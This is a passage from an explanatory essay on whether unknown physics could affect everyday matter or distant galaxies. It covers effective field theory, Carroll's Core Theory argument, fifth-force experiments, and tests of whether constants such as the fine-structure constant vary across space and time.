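Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the Lagrangian, the expression from which a theory's equations follow, and $E$ is the energy of the process. $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the original low-energy theory with adjusted constants. Each $O_n$ is a further kind of interaction, and each $g_n$ is a number that the low-energy theory does not determine. There are infinitely many of these numbers, but the theory is still useful because the factor $(E/\Lambda)^n$ makes nearly all of them negligible when $E$ is far below $\Lambda$.

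Unknown high-energy physics can therefore affect low-energy physics in two ways. It changes constants such as masses and charges, which physicists have to measure anyway, and it adds interactions that become weaker as the energy falls. The choice of $\Lambda$ does not affect the predictions, because the constants change to compensate.

For example, it takes 13.6 electronvolts to pull the electron out of a hydrogen atom. With a cutoff of $10^{11}$ electronvolts, the factor for $n = 2$ is

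$$\left(\frac{13.6}{10^{11}}\right)^2 \approx 2 \times 10^{-20}.$$

If $g_2$ is about 1, the unknown physics changes the atom by roughly 2 parts in $10^{20}$. An error of that relative size in the distance to the Sun would be about 3 nanometres. Even the factor for $n = 1$ is about 1 part in 7 billion.

A suppressed interaction can cause rare events as well as tiny corrections to common ones, and the rare events can be noticeable if no stronger interaction causes them. In the 1930s, Enrico Fermi described beta decay, a kind of radioactivity, as an interaction of four particles at one point. Physicists now know that this was the low-energy effect of the W boson, which was unknown at the time and has a mass of about $8 \times 10^{10}$ electronvolts. Beta decay typically involves energies of about a million electronvolts, at which the suppression factor is about $10^{-10}$, yet carbon-14 still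 turns into nitrogen, with a half-life of about 5,700 years.

### Carroll's argument about everyday matter

Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, uses these ideas to argue that physicists completely know the laws underlying everyday life. He means that one theory correctly describes the particles and forces in the matter around us, and that undiscovered ones make no noticeable difference to it. This theory, which the physicist Frank Wilczek named the Core Theory, combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity where gravity is weak. Carroll does not claim that physicists can explain life or economics, or that physics is nearly finished.

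Carroll's argument starts from the premises that everyday matter obeys some effective quantum field theory and that the Core Theory fits all the data so far. The Core Theory could then be wrong only if the known fields behave differently from how physicists think or if there are additional fields. Carroll argues that the suppression factors, together with experiments, exclude any important change in the known fields, and that additional fields would have to be too heavy, too weakly interacting or too rare to matter.

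An argument by the physicist Steven Weinberg supports the first premise. He argued that a theory will look like a quantum field theory at low energies if it satisfies quantum mechanics and special relativity, keeps widely separated experiments independent of each other, and has particles at low energies. The theory's basic ingredients could still be strings or discrete bits of spacetime. Weinberg called this claim a "folk theorem", because nobody has proved it rigorously. The arguments for it also assume that fields stay close to their values in empty space, which is not true near a black hole.

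Carroll then compares energies. A bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 electronvolts to break, and one proton in a speeding bullet has a kinetic energy of about 0.01 electronvolts. The whole bullet has far more, but the relevant quantity is the energy of each particle. The fusion of two forms of hydrogen releases about $1.8 \times 10^7$ electronvolts. To be safe, Carroll sets the upper limit of everyday energies at $10^9$ electronvolts.

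The LHC smashes protons together at about $10^{13}$ electronvolts, but the particles inside each proton share that energy. Carroll therefore estimates that experiments have thoroughly explored individual collisions up to $10^{11}$ electronvolts, and uses that energy as the cutoff. The $n = 2$ factor is then $(10^9/10^{11})^2$, or 1 in 10,000, at the top of the everyday range, and about 1 in $10^{20}$ for chemistry.

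Newton's theory of gravity came with no such limit. The force between two bodies is $GMm/r^2$, and nothing in that formula indicates where it might fail. It failed where gravity was strong, as Mercury's orbit showed, but as far as anyone could tell from the theory, it might equally have failed where gravity was very weak, or for antimatter. An effective field theory does indicate roughly where it will fail, because the suppressed terms all become important as the energy approaches the cutoff. For example, Fermi's theory of beta decay gives probabilities greater than 1 at energies of several hundred billion electronvolts. Physicists could infer from this that something new had to appear below that energy, and in 1983 they found the W boson.

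Carroll's blog post *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge* (Preposterous Universe) calls this feature unique among physical theories. It is an advantage over Newton's theory, but it gives warning only of failures that come with rising energy. If quantum mechanics broke down for very large objects, for example, no suppression factor would indicate it.

### Why a new particle would show up in colliders

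Suppose an unknown particle X affects electrons by exchanging another particle, Y, with them. Crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theory, relates the probability of this process to the probability of a second one, in which an electron and a positron (its antiparticle) annihilate to make a Y, which then turns into an X and an anti-X. Rotating a diagram of the first process by ninety degrees gives the second, if any particle that now travels backwards in time is treated as an antiparticle. So if X can affect ordinary matter, a collider with enough energy can make it.

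X would have to be electrically neutral and unaffected by the strong nuclear force, or physicists would have noticed it long ago. It would therefore leave no track in a detector. But colliders can count types of particles that leave no track, as the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP) at CERN did with neutrinos between 1989 and 1995.

LEP produced millions of Z bosons, heavy particles that decay almost at once into quarks, neutrinos or charged particles such as electrons. Every additional kind of particle that a Z can decay into shortens its life and leaves fewer decays that detectors can see. Janot and Jadach (2019), in *Improved Bhabha cross section at LEP*, give the formula for the number of kinds of neutrino, $N_\nu$:

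$$1.991\,N_\nu = \sqrt{\frac{12\pi R}{m_Z^2\,\sigma}} - R - 3 - \delta$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how often collisions at the peak energy produce a Z that decays into quarks, $R$ is the ratio of those decays to decays into one kind of charged particle, and $m_Z$ is the mass of the Z. The number 1.991 is the predicted ratio of decays into one kind of neutrino to decays into one kind of charged particle, and $\delta$ is a small correction. The right-hand side came to 5.943, so $N_\nu$ is about 2.98.

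The official result, which Carroll quotes, was 2.9840 ± 0.0082. It was two standard errors below 3, and for years nobody knew why. Part of the reason was that the experiments had slightly miscounted their collisions. They estimated the number of collisions from electrons and positrons that glanced off each other at small angles, but the electric charge of the beams bent their paths. According to *Beam-beam effects on the luminosity measurement at LEP* (2019), the experiments had not allowed for this. The correction raised the result by about 0.007. Janot and Jadach then recalculated how often such glancing collisions should happen, and arrived at 2.9963 ± 0.0074.

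The mistake went unnoticed for about two decades in a measurement that many physicists had checked, and correcting both it and the calculation moved the result by one and a half times its stated error. This supports the warning by Ord and colleagues that careful work can contain flaws. But the mistake never threatened the conclusion that there are three kinds of light neutrino, since 4 is more than 130 standard errors away. The new figure leaves slightly more room for an undiscovered particle. Two standard errors above the old value is almost exactly 3, whereas two above the new value is 3.011, enough for a particle that the Z decays into about 1% as often as into one kind of neutrino.

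Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than about $4 \times 10^{10}$ electronvolts interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos hardly interact at all. About 10 trillion of them cross every square centimetre near the Earth each second, yet only about one interacts with an atom in a given person's body in a typical lifetime. The conclusion depends heavily on the Z measurement, which is most sensitive to particles that the Z can decay into. A particle that the Z does not decay into would have to be detected in other searches, such as those for collisions in which energy goes missing, and Carroll relies on those as well.

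Present colliders might be unable to produce a particle much heavier than $10^{11}$ electronvolts, but any such particles must be rare, because astronomers would have detected their gravity if their total mass exceeded the known amount of dark matter. Carroll calculates that the Solar System can contain at most $3 \times 10^{11}/m$ of them per litre, where $m$ is each particle's mass in electronvolts. That allows three per litre at $10^{11}$ electronvolts and about one in 33 litres at $10^{13}$, whereas a litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules.

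### Forces too weak for colliders to detect

Particles that interact too weakly for any collider to detect could still produce a noticeable force if enough of them acted together. Nobody has ever detected a single graviton, the supposed particle of gravity, but gravity keeps us on the ground because every particle in the Earth contributes to it. Physicists call an undiscovered force of this kind a fifth force, after gravity, electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. They usually describe it as a change in the gravitational energy of two masses:

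$$V(r) = -\frac{G m_1 m_2}{r}\left(1 + \alpha\, e^{-r/\lambda}\right)$$

$\alpha$ is the strength of the new force compared with gravity, and $\lambda$ is its range. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is a millimetre, the energy at a distance of one millimetre is 37% greater than Newton's theory predicts, but at a centimetre it is less than 0.005% greater. Lighter force-carrying particles give longer ranges, and a particle with a mass of 1 electronvolt gives a range of about 0.2 micrometres.

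Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki (2026), in *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law*, review which experiments set the tightest limits at each range, leaving aside evidence from stars:

| Range of the force | Tightest limits | What the experimenters look for |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 picometres | LHC | Collisions in which energy goes missing |
| 10 picometres to 10 nanometres | Slow neutrons | Unexpected scattering of neutrons by atoms |
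| 10 nanometres to 1 micrometre | Casimir experiments | Extra attraction between surfaces very close together |
| 1 micrometre to 1 millimetre | Torsion balances in Washington State and Wuhan | A twist in a hanging object as another mass moves nearby |
| 1 millimetre to 1 metre | Torsion balance in Wuhan | The same, at larger separations |
| Over 1 metre | Geophysics and astronomy | Departures from Newton's law over long distances |

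*New Test of the Gravitational 1/r^2 Law* (Lee and Adelberger, 2020) describes a balance in which a platinum disc 54 micrometres thick hangs from a long wire close to a second, turning disc. Both discs have patterns that repeat 18 times and 120 times around the circle, so gravity should twist the hanging disc 18 and 120 times per turn. A thin gold-coated membrane between them blocks electric forces. The experimenters varied the gap from 3 millimetres down to 52 micrometres, and in effect measured the strength of gravity to about 1% at around 50 micrometres. *Sub-millimeter Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-square Law*, by Hoyle, Kapner and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the experiment. That version had already excluded new forces as strong as gravity with ranges of 197 micrometres or more. At a range of centimetres, the Wuhan group has excluded new forces stronger than one ten-thousandth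 of gravity.

The limits are weaker at shorter distances because small objects attract each other less and electric forces are harder to block. The Casimir force, a quantum attraction between metal surfaces, can also hide a new force at these distances. Murata and colleagues describe how one group addressed this by holding a gold-coated sphere above a turning disc with alternating areas of gold and silicon under the same thin layer of gold. The Casimir force depends mainly on the top layer, so it hardly changes as the disc turns, whereas a force that acts on mass should be stronger over the denser gold. *Constraining Yukawa-type interaction and coupling constant of axionlike particles to nucleons* (2025) uses the diffraction of argon atoms by a fine grating to improve on other Casimir limits between 1 and 2 nanometres.

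Murata and colleagues also cover the theories with extra dimensions that led to the worry about black holes at the LHC. If there are two extra dimensions, measurements with the Wuhan balance show that gravity can depart from Newton's law only below about 11 micrometres, and LHC results lower this limit to about 4 micrometres. If there are more than two, only the LHC gives useful limits.

Neutron stars, which form when massive stars collapse, give even tighter limits between about a micrometre and a picometre. Astronomers can estimate how fast the older ones cool from their ages and brightness. If colliding neutrons and protons also emitted an undiscovered light particle, it would carry heat away and the stars would be cooler than they are. In *Leading bounds on micro- to picometer fifth forces from neutron star cooling*, Fiorillo, Lella and colleagues (2025) compared simulated cooling histories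 with five neutron stars between about 350,000 and 850,000 years old and found no sign of this extra heat loss. At ranges from about 2 to 200 nanometres, they exclude forces on neutrons and protons more than 40 billion times as strong as gravity. They estimate that uncertainty about how nuclear matter behaves could change their limit on the particle's interaction strength by a factor of two or three.

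The electric force between two protons is about $10^{36}$ times their gravitational attraction. A new force at the limit, forty billion times as strong as gravity, would therefore be only about $3 \times 10^{-26}$ times as strong as the electric one. Even neutral atoms attract and repel each other electrically at short distances, so the new force would make no practical difference to a molecule.

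A force with a very long range is hard to detect for a different reason. *Projected Sensitivity of a Differential Torsion Sensor* (2026) shows that such a force weakens with distance exactly as gravity does. If it acted equally on all matter, it would look like slightly stronger gravity. But most such forces would act differently on different materials, so physicists test whether different materials fall at the same rate.

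Ross, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *An Improved Torsion Balance Test of the Equivalence Principle Towards the Sun*, hung four pieces of beryllium and four of aluminium from a quartz fibre 22 micrometres thick. They mounted the apparatus on a turntable that rotated about once every 36 minutes, and ran it from July 2024 to July 2025. Nearby construction and a hardware failure left them with 186 days of good data. The two metals accelerate towards the Sun at the same rate to within about 2 parts in 10 trillion, which is four times better than the previous limit for the Sun.

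The MICROSCOPE satellite set a still tighter limit using titanium and platinum. It measured the force needed to keep a mass of each metal in exactly the same orbit (Rebray, Reynaud and colleagues, 2017, *The MICROSCOPE mission*). Ross and colleagues report a final limit of $5.5 \times 10^{-15}$. Under that limit, two balls of these metals that fell a kilometre in a vacuum would end up less than a tenth of an atom's width apart.

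These tests work for electrons, protons and neutrons because three kinds of particle can be combined in only a few ways, and different materials contain them in different proportions. They would miss a force that acted only on muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. *Neutron Star Bounds on Muonic Fifth Forces from Picometer to Meter Scales* (2026) uses neutron stars to look for such a force, because muons are abundant there and scarce in ordinary matter. That scarcity also means the force would have little effect on ordinary matter.

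### What follows for distant regions

The suppression factor depends on energy and a cutoff, but not on location. Suppose the galaxy 100 billion light years away has the same fields and constants as our region. Carbon bonds there have the same few electronvolts of energy, and unknown high-energy physics changes them by the same negligible amount. Any unknown force must also be as weak there as here. So undiscovered physics can't alter chemistry in that galaxy or give life there an energy source that life on Earth has missed. This removes one doubt about life in that galaxy, but the larger doubts about its planets and their history remain.

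The limit on heavy particles depends partly on boundary conditions, because it uses the density of dark matter near the Sun (three particles per litre). The density could be thousands of times higher near the centre of another galaxy, but that would still be tiny compared with $10^{22}$ molecules per litre, so the conclusion about chemistry still holds.

The condition that the constants are the same matters much more. In Wilson's account, high-energy physics helps to set the masses and charges that appear at low energies. If an unknown heavy field had a different value in the remote galaxy, electrons might have a different mass there, which would change all of chemistry. Effective field theory allows this, so astronomers have to measure whether the constants are the same elsewhere.

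The Core Theory already includes local energy conservation, so Carroll's argument is not independent evidence against the perpetual motion machine. The mathematician Emmy Noether proved that any theory of this kind conserves energy if its equations do not change over time. But the argument does help with the catch-all, because if nearly every deeper theory looks like an effective field theory at low energies, then even one that nobody has formulated probably does too. So even if the catch-all is true, energy conservation is unlikely to fail by enough to run a machine, provided that Weinberg's conditions hold and the equations do not change over time.

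Carroll excludes black holes, the early universe, the surroundings of neutron stars, dark matter and dark energy from the argument. An unknown mechanism could therefore change how a remote galaxy rotates or what happens inside its black holes without changing its chemistry. The argument also excludes the most energetic cosmic rays, which have about a billion times the cutoff energy.

### Premises that could be false

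One premise is locality. In an effective field theory, the force that an object exerts is the sum of the contributions of its particles. Carroll imagines a force that the particles in a human brain produce together but would not produce if rearranged into a cantaloupe. Experiments with metal discs would never detect it. Carroll knows of no careful study of this possibility and sees little motivation for one. The inventor of a perpetual motion machine could similarly claim that a force appears only when the wheels are in the right arrangement. Experiments cannot exclude every such arrangement, so the case against these forces rests on their low prior probability and on how well the ordinary rule works for everything from crystals to proteins.

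Lorentz invariance, the symmetry underlying special relativity, may also be only approximate. It means that the laws are the same for observers who move at different steady speeds or face in different directions. If spacetime were grainy at very short distances, the symmetry might fail there, and the failure could survive Wilson's averaging and appear at low energies without becoming much smaller. Very precise experiments have found no such effect, so either the symmetry is exact or something keeps its violations out of low-energy physics.

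The most doubtful premise is naturalness, the expectation that the numbers $g_n$ are neither huge nor tiny. Carroll points out that this holds in theories where physicists can calculate the numbers, but there is at least one large apparent exception. With a cutoff of $10^{11}$ electronvolts, the natural value for the energy density of empty space is about $10^{54}$ times larger than the value that would explain the accelerating expansion. The Higgs boson also seems unnaturally light if no new physics appears until very high energies. Physicists expected the LHC to find new particles partly because those particles would have explained the Higgs boson's low mass.

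These failures weaken Carroll's argument less than their size suggests. In both cases, a quantity that should grow with the cutoff is much smaller than expected, whereas unknown physics could affect chemistry only if a suppressed term were much larger than expected. $g_2$ would have to be about 50 trillion to change the hydrogen atom by even one part in a million. Since the suppression weakens as the energy rises, an interaction that strong would dominate collisions at $10^9$ electronvolts, and physicists would have noticed it decades ago. Collider results are therefore evidence against unnaturally large terms, even without assuming naturalness.

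### Critics of effective theories

A commenter on Carroll's blog post objected that there are "to [sic] many ifs here". This is a fair complaint about how the conclusion is sometimes worded. Wilson's method shows that low-energy physics is insensitive to changes in high-energy physics, but only among theories that satisfy the premises. A theory that violates them could be sensitive in ways nobody has calculated. Carroll's argument therefore supports no more confidence than physicists should have in quantum mechanics, relativity and locality at everyday energies. That confidence is high because many kinds of experiment have tested each of them, but it does not come from the mathematics of effective theories.

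Another reader compared present biologists to scientists who had never discovered quantum mechanics. Those scientists would study photosynthesis, assume that chemistry could explain it, and blame any gaps on its complexity. The reader argued that physics beyond quantum mechanics might likewise be at work in our own cells, and that nobody can be sure it isn't until someone derives biology from physics. But the scientists in this story would have had other evidence that their physics was incomplete, such as the colours of light that hot gases emit. The Core Theory has passed every comparable test on atoms and molecules. The objection is stronger if the unknown forces appear only in complicated systems, so it again depends on whether locality holds.

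A third reader pointed out that a physicist might drink a beer to celebrate discovering a particle, in which case the new particle would have affected everyday life. Someone replied that any explanation of why the physicist drank the beer would involve detectors, screens and brains, all made of known particles. The phrase "makes no difference" still needs some care, since one rare event can have large consequences if people build equipment to amplify it. But the example does not suggest that unknown particles affect ordinary processes such as fermentation.

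The philosopher McKenzie accepts that effective field theory explains why physics has different levels of description, but argues that the relation between successive effective theories cannot be "grounding", the term many metaphysicians use for how facts at one level depend on facts at a deeper one. Even if this is right, Carroll needs only the weaker claim of supervenience, that two situations can't differ at the everyday level without some difference in the underlying fields.

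Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, also questions the weaker claim. The usual assumption is that large-scale behaviour depends entirely on small-scale behaviour. Adlam argues that quantum field theory does not require this assumption, because the mathematics of renormalization can usually be run in either direction. Physicists who believe in a deepest level often treat the cutoff as a real minimum distance, while others see an endless series of effective theories, each valid at its own scale. Adlam suggests that small-scale behaviour might instead arise from constraints at larger scales, but does not claim to have shown this.

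If Adlam's suggestion were correct, how matter behaves in a remote galaxy might depend on some large-scale constraint as well as on which fields exist there. Nobody has proposed a constraint that would alter chemistry. One that was the same everywhere would presumably have shown up in experiments here, so it would have to differ between that galaxy and ours. There is no evidence for such a local exception, whether in a constraint or in a force.

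## Measurements of whether the laws hold far away

Laboratory limits on unknown forces apply to a remote galaxy only if constants such as the electron's mass have the same values there. According to Uzan's *Fundamental constants* (2024), the physicist Paul Dirac was probably the first to question whether the constants of physics are really constant.

Dirac (1937), in *The Cosmological Constants*, proposed that gravity weakens as the universe ages. The electric force between an electron and a proton is about $10^{39}$ times their gravitational attraction. The age of the universe, then estimated at about 2 billion years, is also about $10^{39}$ in atomic units of time (one unit is roughly $10^{-23}$ seconds). Dirac thought that two such enormous numbers would not agree by accident. Since the age keeps growing, he reasoned that the ratio of the forces must grow with it, so gravity must weaken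 in inverse proportion to the age. By the same reasoning, the number of protons and neutrons in the universe must grow as the square of the age. Dirac conceded that nobody had any evidence of such an increase, but he defended the hypothesis by arguing that physics was "much too imperfect" to rule it out.

The hypothesis had consequences closer to home, as Edward Teller pointed out in 1948. If gravity was stronger in the past, the Sun burned faster and the Earth orbited closer to it. *Varying Alpha* (2009) gives the steps. The Sun's luminosity $L$ varies as $G^7$, where $G$ is the strength of gravity, and the radius $R$ of the Earth's orbit varies as $1/G$. The Earth's surface temperature therefore varies as

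$$\left(\frac{L}{R^2}\right)^{1/4} \propto \left(G^7 \times G^2\right)^{1/4} = G^{9/4}.$$

Under Dirac's hypothesis that gravity weakens over time, if the universe were 2 billion years old, gravity would have been 14% stronger 250 million years ago than it is now. Earth's average temperature would then have been about 115 °C, compared with 15 °C today, but fossils show that the seas were full of life at the time. *Gravitation and the earth sciences* (2015) reports that Teller called Dirac's hypothesis probably wrong, while others often cited his argument as proof that it was.

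Teller was right to be cautious, because the age of the universe he used was wrong. In a universe 13.8 billion years old, the same formula makes the Earth of 250 million years ago only about 12 degrees warmer than today, which fish could survive. The argument still works for 3.5 billion years ago, when life already existed and the formula gives about 280 °C. *Expanding Earth and declining gravity* (Kragh, 2015) describes how the physicist Pascual Jordan held on to Dirac's idea and thought that weakening gravity had let the Earth expand and crack its crust into continents. By 1962 Jordan was calling Dirac's hypothesis "an established fact", shortly before plate tectonics explained the continents better.

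A much better test now comes from timing laser pulses to reflectors on the Moon, which observatories have done for more than 56 years. If gravity weakened at Dirac's rate, about 7 parts in 100 billion per year for a universe of the present age, the Moon's orbit would widen by nearly 3 centimetres a year on top of the widening caused by tides. *Solar System Experiments in the Search for Dark Energy and Dark Matter* (2025) gives the measured change in $G$ as $(-5.0 \pm 9.6) \times 10^{-15}$ per year, which is consistent with zero. Dirac's rate is over 7,000 times the uncertainty. *NovaMoon* (2026) explains that the orbits of planets give weaker limits because a lighter Sun has the same effect on an orbit as weaker gravity, and nobody knows exactly how much mass the Sun is losing.

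### Laws that depend on the state of the universe

Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold, two of the founders of the steady-state theory, raised a more general doubt in *The Steady-State Theory of the Expanding Universe* (1948). In a laboratory, physicists can tell laws from accidental conditions by changing the conditions and seeing what stays the same. Bondi and Gold pointed out that nobody can do this with the whole universe, so if it was once much denser, physicists can't be sure that the same laws held then.

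Ernst Mach's argument about rotation gave a physical reason to think the laws might differ far away. A pendulum at the North Pole keeps swinging in the same plane relative to the distant stars while the Earth turns beneath it. Mach argued that this cannot be a coincidence and that distant matter must determine what counts as not rotating. If he was right, laboratory results might depend on how much matter the rest of the universe contains, because no laboratory is shielded from it. Old light from distant galaxies would then be hard to interpret, because unfamiliar processes might have produced it.

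Bondi and Gold assumed that, on a large scale, the universe is the same at every time as well as every place. They called this the perfect cosmological principle. They argued that without it people could choose almost any variation in the laws of physics, and "cosmology is no longer a science", but they did not claim that it must be true. Since the universe is expanding, the principle requires the slow creation of new matter, and they noted that no experiment had tested the conservation of matter precisely enough to rule this out.

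The universe changes over time, so the perfect cosmological principle is false. By Bondi and Gold's reasoning, that leaves no basis for assuming that the laws are constant. But they were too pessimistic about what astronomers can learn from distant light. An atom emits or absorbs light at many wavelengths, and the pattern of wavelengths depends on the physical constants, so astronomers can check whether distant atoms are like ours instead of assuming it.

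In Uzan's account, Jordan realized that a constant that changes has to be a field with its own equations of motion, so discovering that a constant varies would amount to discovering a new field. *Varying Alpha* notes that energy is still conserved in the theories that Jordan and others developed, even though conservation depends on the equations staying the same over time and a drifting constant appears to change them. In these theories, the field loses whatever energy ordinary matter gains. A varying constant would therefore be a real unknown mechanism, but it would not by itself supply the free energy that a perpetual motion machine needs.

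### How spectral lines test a constant

Most tests are of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force:

$$\alpha = \frac{e^2}{4\pi\varepsilon_0\hbar c} \approx \frac{1}{137.036}$$

Here $e$ is the charge of the electron, $\varepsilon_0$ the electric constant, $\hbar$ Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$, and $c$ the speed of light. The units cancel, so $\alpha$ is a pure number with the same value in any system of units. This is important because rulers and clocks are made of atoms, so a measured change in the speed of light alone might really be a change in the ruler.

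Oxygen that has lost two electrons emits a pair of green lines, at 4960.295 and 5008.240 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Constraints on the variation of the fine-structure constant*, explain that the gap between the lines, divided by their average wavelength, is proportional to $\alpha^2$. In the laboratory that ratio is

$$\frac{5008.240 - 4960.295}{4984.268} = 0.0096193.$$

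Light from a galaxy at redshift 9 has stretched by a factor of 10, so the lines should arrive at 49,602.95 and 50,082.40 ångströms. The gap and the average are both ten times larger, so their ratio is unchanged, whereas a different $\alpha$ would change it. If an astronomer instead found the second line at 50,082.50, the ratio would be 0.0096213, which is about 0.02% too large. Because the ratio depends on the square of $\alpha$, $\alpha$ would have been about 0.01% larger in that galaxy.

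That shift of 0.1 ångström is less than a hundredth of a pixel in the spectrograph that the James Webb Space Telescope uses for most of these galaxies. Jiang and colleagues therefore combined 621 spectra of 578 galaxies, at redshifts from 2.5 to 9.5. The telescope has no lamp for checking wavelengths, so they calibrated the spectra indirectly, and they left out a second set of data because its wavelengths were not accurate enough. They found a relative change in $\alpha$ of $(0.2 \pm 0.7) \times 10^{-4}$. The oldest light in the sample left its galaxy when the universe was about 500 million years old. *Time Variation of Fine-Structure Constant* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used the same pair of lines in 86 spectra from a ground-based telescope, at redshifts from 1.1 to 3.7, and found a relative change of $(-3 \pm 6) \times 10^{-5}$.

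### The disputed dipole

Quasars, the very bright centres of some distant galaxies, allow finer tests. Gas clouds between a quasar and the Earth absorb its light at particular wavelengths, producing absorption lines. A change in $\alpha$ would generally shift the lines of heavier atoms more than those of lighter ones. Comparing many lines from several elements in the same cloud is about ten times more sensitive than comparing a single pair, but it also introduces more sources of error.

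In 1999, the astronomer John Webb and colleagues reported that $\alpha$ had been slightly smaller in the past. By 2011 the group had observed 293 clouds with the Keck telescopes in Hawaii and the Very Large Telescope (VLT) in Chile. The constant now seemed to be larger in one direction of the sky and smaller in the opposite one, by about 10 parts per million, a pattern physicists call a dipole. Chance would produce a fluctuation that large less than once in 10,000 times, so either $\alpha$ varied across the universe or something was wrong with the measurements.

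According to *Fundamental physics with ESPRESSO* (Murphy, Molaro and colleagues, 2021), the spectrographs were probably miscalibrated. Astronomers had calibrated them with lamps, but starlight and lamplight take slightly different paths through the instrument. When Jonathan Whitmore and Murphy compared 20 years of spectra of asteroids and Sun-like stars with an accurate solar spectrum, they found distortions of up to about 200 metres per second across every 1,000 ångströms. A change of one part per million in $\alpha$ moves the spectral lines relative to each other by the equivalent of about 20 metres per second, so the distortions were large enough to imitate a change of 10 parts per million. They account for most of the VLT signal and part of the Keck one.

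ESPRESSO, a newer spectrograph on the VLT, avoids this problem. Optical fibres feed it, a sealed vacuum chamber keeps it stable, and a laser that emits thousands of evenly spaced wavelengths calibrates it to about 1 metre per second. Murphy and colleagues observed one bright quasar for 16 hours and kept the result hidden from themselves until they had finished the analysis. They measured a change in $\alpha$ of 1.3 parts per million, with a statistical error of 1.3 and a systematic error of 0.4. The average of this result and 28 earlier measurements free of the distortions was −0.5 parts per million, with corresponding errors of 0.5 and 0.4.

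Webb's group has not conceded. In *The Mystery of Alpha and the Isotopes* (2024), Webb, Lee and colleagues analysed the same ESPRESSO spectrum with software that builds its models without human choices. They found that $\alpha$ differed by seven standard errors between two neighbouring regions of gas. But that result assumes that magnesium there has the same mix of isotopes as on Earth, where 79% is magnesium-24. Heavier isotopes absorb at slightly different wavelengths, so an unusual mix looks like a change in $\alpha$. If one region has the terrestrial mix and the other has only magnesium-24, the difference falls to two standard errors and both regions agree with the terrestrial value of $\alpha$. It would be odd for adjacent clouds to have such different isotopes, as Webb and colleagues point out, but stars are known to produce isotopes in varying proportions, while nobody has confirmed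 a variation in $\alpha$.

The best new evidence comes from radio astronomy. Muller, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A sub-ppm upper limit on the cosmological variations of the fine structure constant*, used the ALMA array in Chile to compare lines of water with lines of CH, a molecule of one carbon and one hydrogen atom. Different isotopes give well-separated lines at these wavelengths, and an atomic clock controls the receiver. The lines also depend on $\mu$, the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, so a change in either constant would shift CH relative to water by a velocity $\delta v$:

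$$\frac{\delta v}{c} = 1.6\,\frac{\Delta\alpha}{\alpha} + 0.8\,\frac{\Delta\mu}{\mu}$$

The better of the two clouds, at redshift 0.89, shows a shift of $-0.048 \pm 0.028$ kilometres per second. Allowing three standard errors, the shift is at most 0.132 kilometres per second, or 0.44 millionths of the speed of light. Dividing by 1.6 gives a change in $\alpha$ of at most 0.275 parts per million. Earlier observations of methanol in the same cloud limit changes in $\mu$ to 0.54 parts per million, which adds another 0.27 to the uncertainty. The final limit on the change in $\alpha$ is 0.55 parts per million for this cloud and 1.5 for the second, at redshift 0.68.

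Both clouds lie within about 40 degrees of an end of the claimed dipole. A dipole of 8 parts per million, the strength Muller and colleagues quote, should produce a change of at least 6 parts per million there, unless it is weaker at these distances than farther out. *The fine structure constant* (2025) still reports a preference of 3.7 standard errors for spatial variation, and *The Cosmological Parameters (2025)* (2026) calls claims of a varying $\alpha$ controversial. After the ALMA result, a variation as large as originally claimed looks unlikely. A larger set of quasar spectra from ESPRESSO, described in *From the Intergalactic to the Interstellar Scales* (2025), should allow a test along many lines of sight with one well-calibrated instrument.

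### A natural reactor and the best clocks

About 2 billion years ago, uranium ore at Oklo, in what is now Gabon, became a natural nuclear reactor. One product of fission, samarium-149, absorbs slow neutrons extremely well because of a resonance at only about 0.1 electronvolts. If the resonance had been at a different energy, the reactor would have used up much less samarium. The isotopes left in the ore show that the resonance has moved by no more than about 0.1 electronvolts since then. The electric energy of the nucleus changes by about a million electronvolts when it absorbs a neutron, and the position of the resonance depends on that difference. A change of one part in 10 million in the fine-structure constant, $\alpha$, would therefore have moved the resonance by 0.1 electronvolts.

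*Energy injection versus scaling symmetry as solutions to the Hubble tension* (2026) lists that figure, $10^{-7}$, as the Oklo limit on $\alpha$. However, *Variation of fundamental constants* (2007) argues that Oklo can't limit $\alpha$ at all, because the resonance depends far more on the masses of quarks, and a change in those could hide a change in $\alpha$. *Fundamental constants and tests of general relativity* (2009) points out that the interpretation also requires a model of the reactor's temperature and water. Oklo is best understood as a test of a combination of constants. Two of them could have changed undetected, but only if their effects cancelled very precisely.

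Atomic clocks test whether $\alpha$ is changing now. In *Optical Ion Clock with Engineered Immunity to Motion-Induced Frequency Shifts* (2026), Lide, Hardin and Sanner trapped a single ytterbium ion and measured the ratio of two of its transition frequencies to about 17 digits. The two frequencies shift in opposite directions when $\alpha$ changes. Combined with older measurements of the same ratio, their result gives a drift in $\alpha$ of $(2.4 \pm 2.7) \times 10^{-19}$ per year. *The 229Th Isomer* (2026) gives a slightly tighter limit from other ytterbium measurements, $(1.8 \pm 2.5) \times 10^{-19}$ per year.

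A new kind of clock, based on the nucleus of thorium-229, may detect much smaller changes in the fine-structure constant, $\alpha$. The nucleus has a transition of only 8.4 electronvolts. *Sensitivity of the 229mTh clock transition to the fine-structure constant* (2026) puts the change in its electric energy at tens to hundreds of thousands of electronvolts, which other nuclear forces must cancel almost exactly. A tiny change in $\alpha$ would upset that balance. *Colloquium* (2026) quotes an estimate that the fractional change in the transition's frequency is about 8,200 times the fractional change in $\alpha$. In June 2026, two groups reported the first working nuclear clocks in solid crystals.

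The early results in *A thorium-229 optical nuclear clock with feedback loop* (2026) are mixed. For fields that would make $\alpha$ oscillate, the clock's limits are similar to those from the best atomic clocks, and for oscillating nuclear constants they are 100 to 1,000 times tighter. For a steady drift, the limit is about $4 \times 10^{-18}$ per day, thousands of times looser than the ytterbium limit. *On the Structure of the Nuclear-Clock Isotope 229Th Beyond Quadratic Order* (2026) reports that the shape of the nucleus makes the clock's sensitivity to changes in $\alpha$ very uncertain, so nobody can yet convert a null result into an exact limit on $\alpha$.

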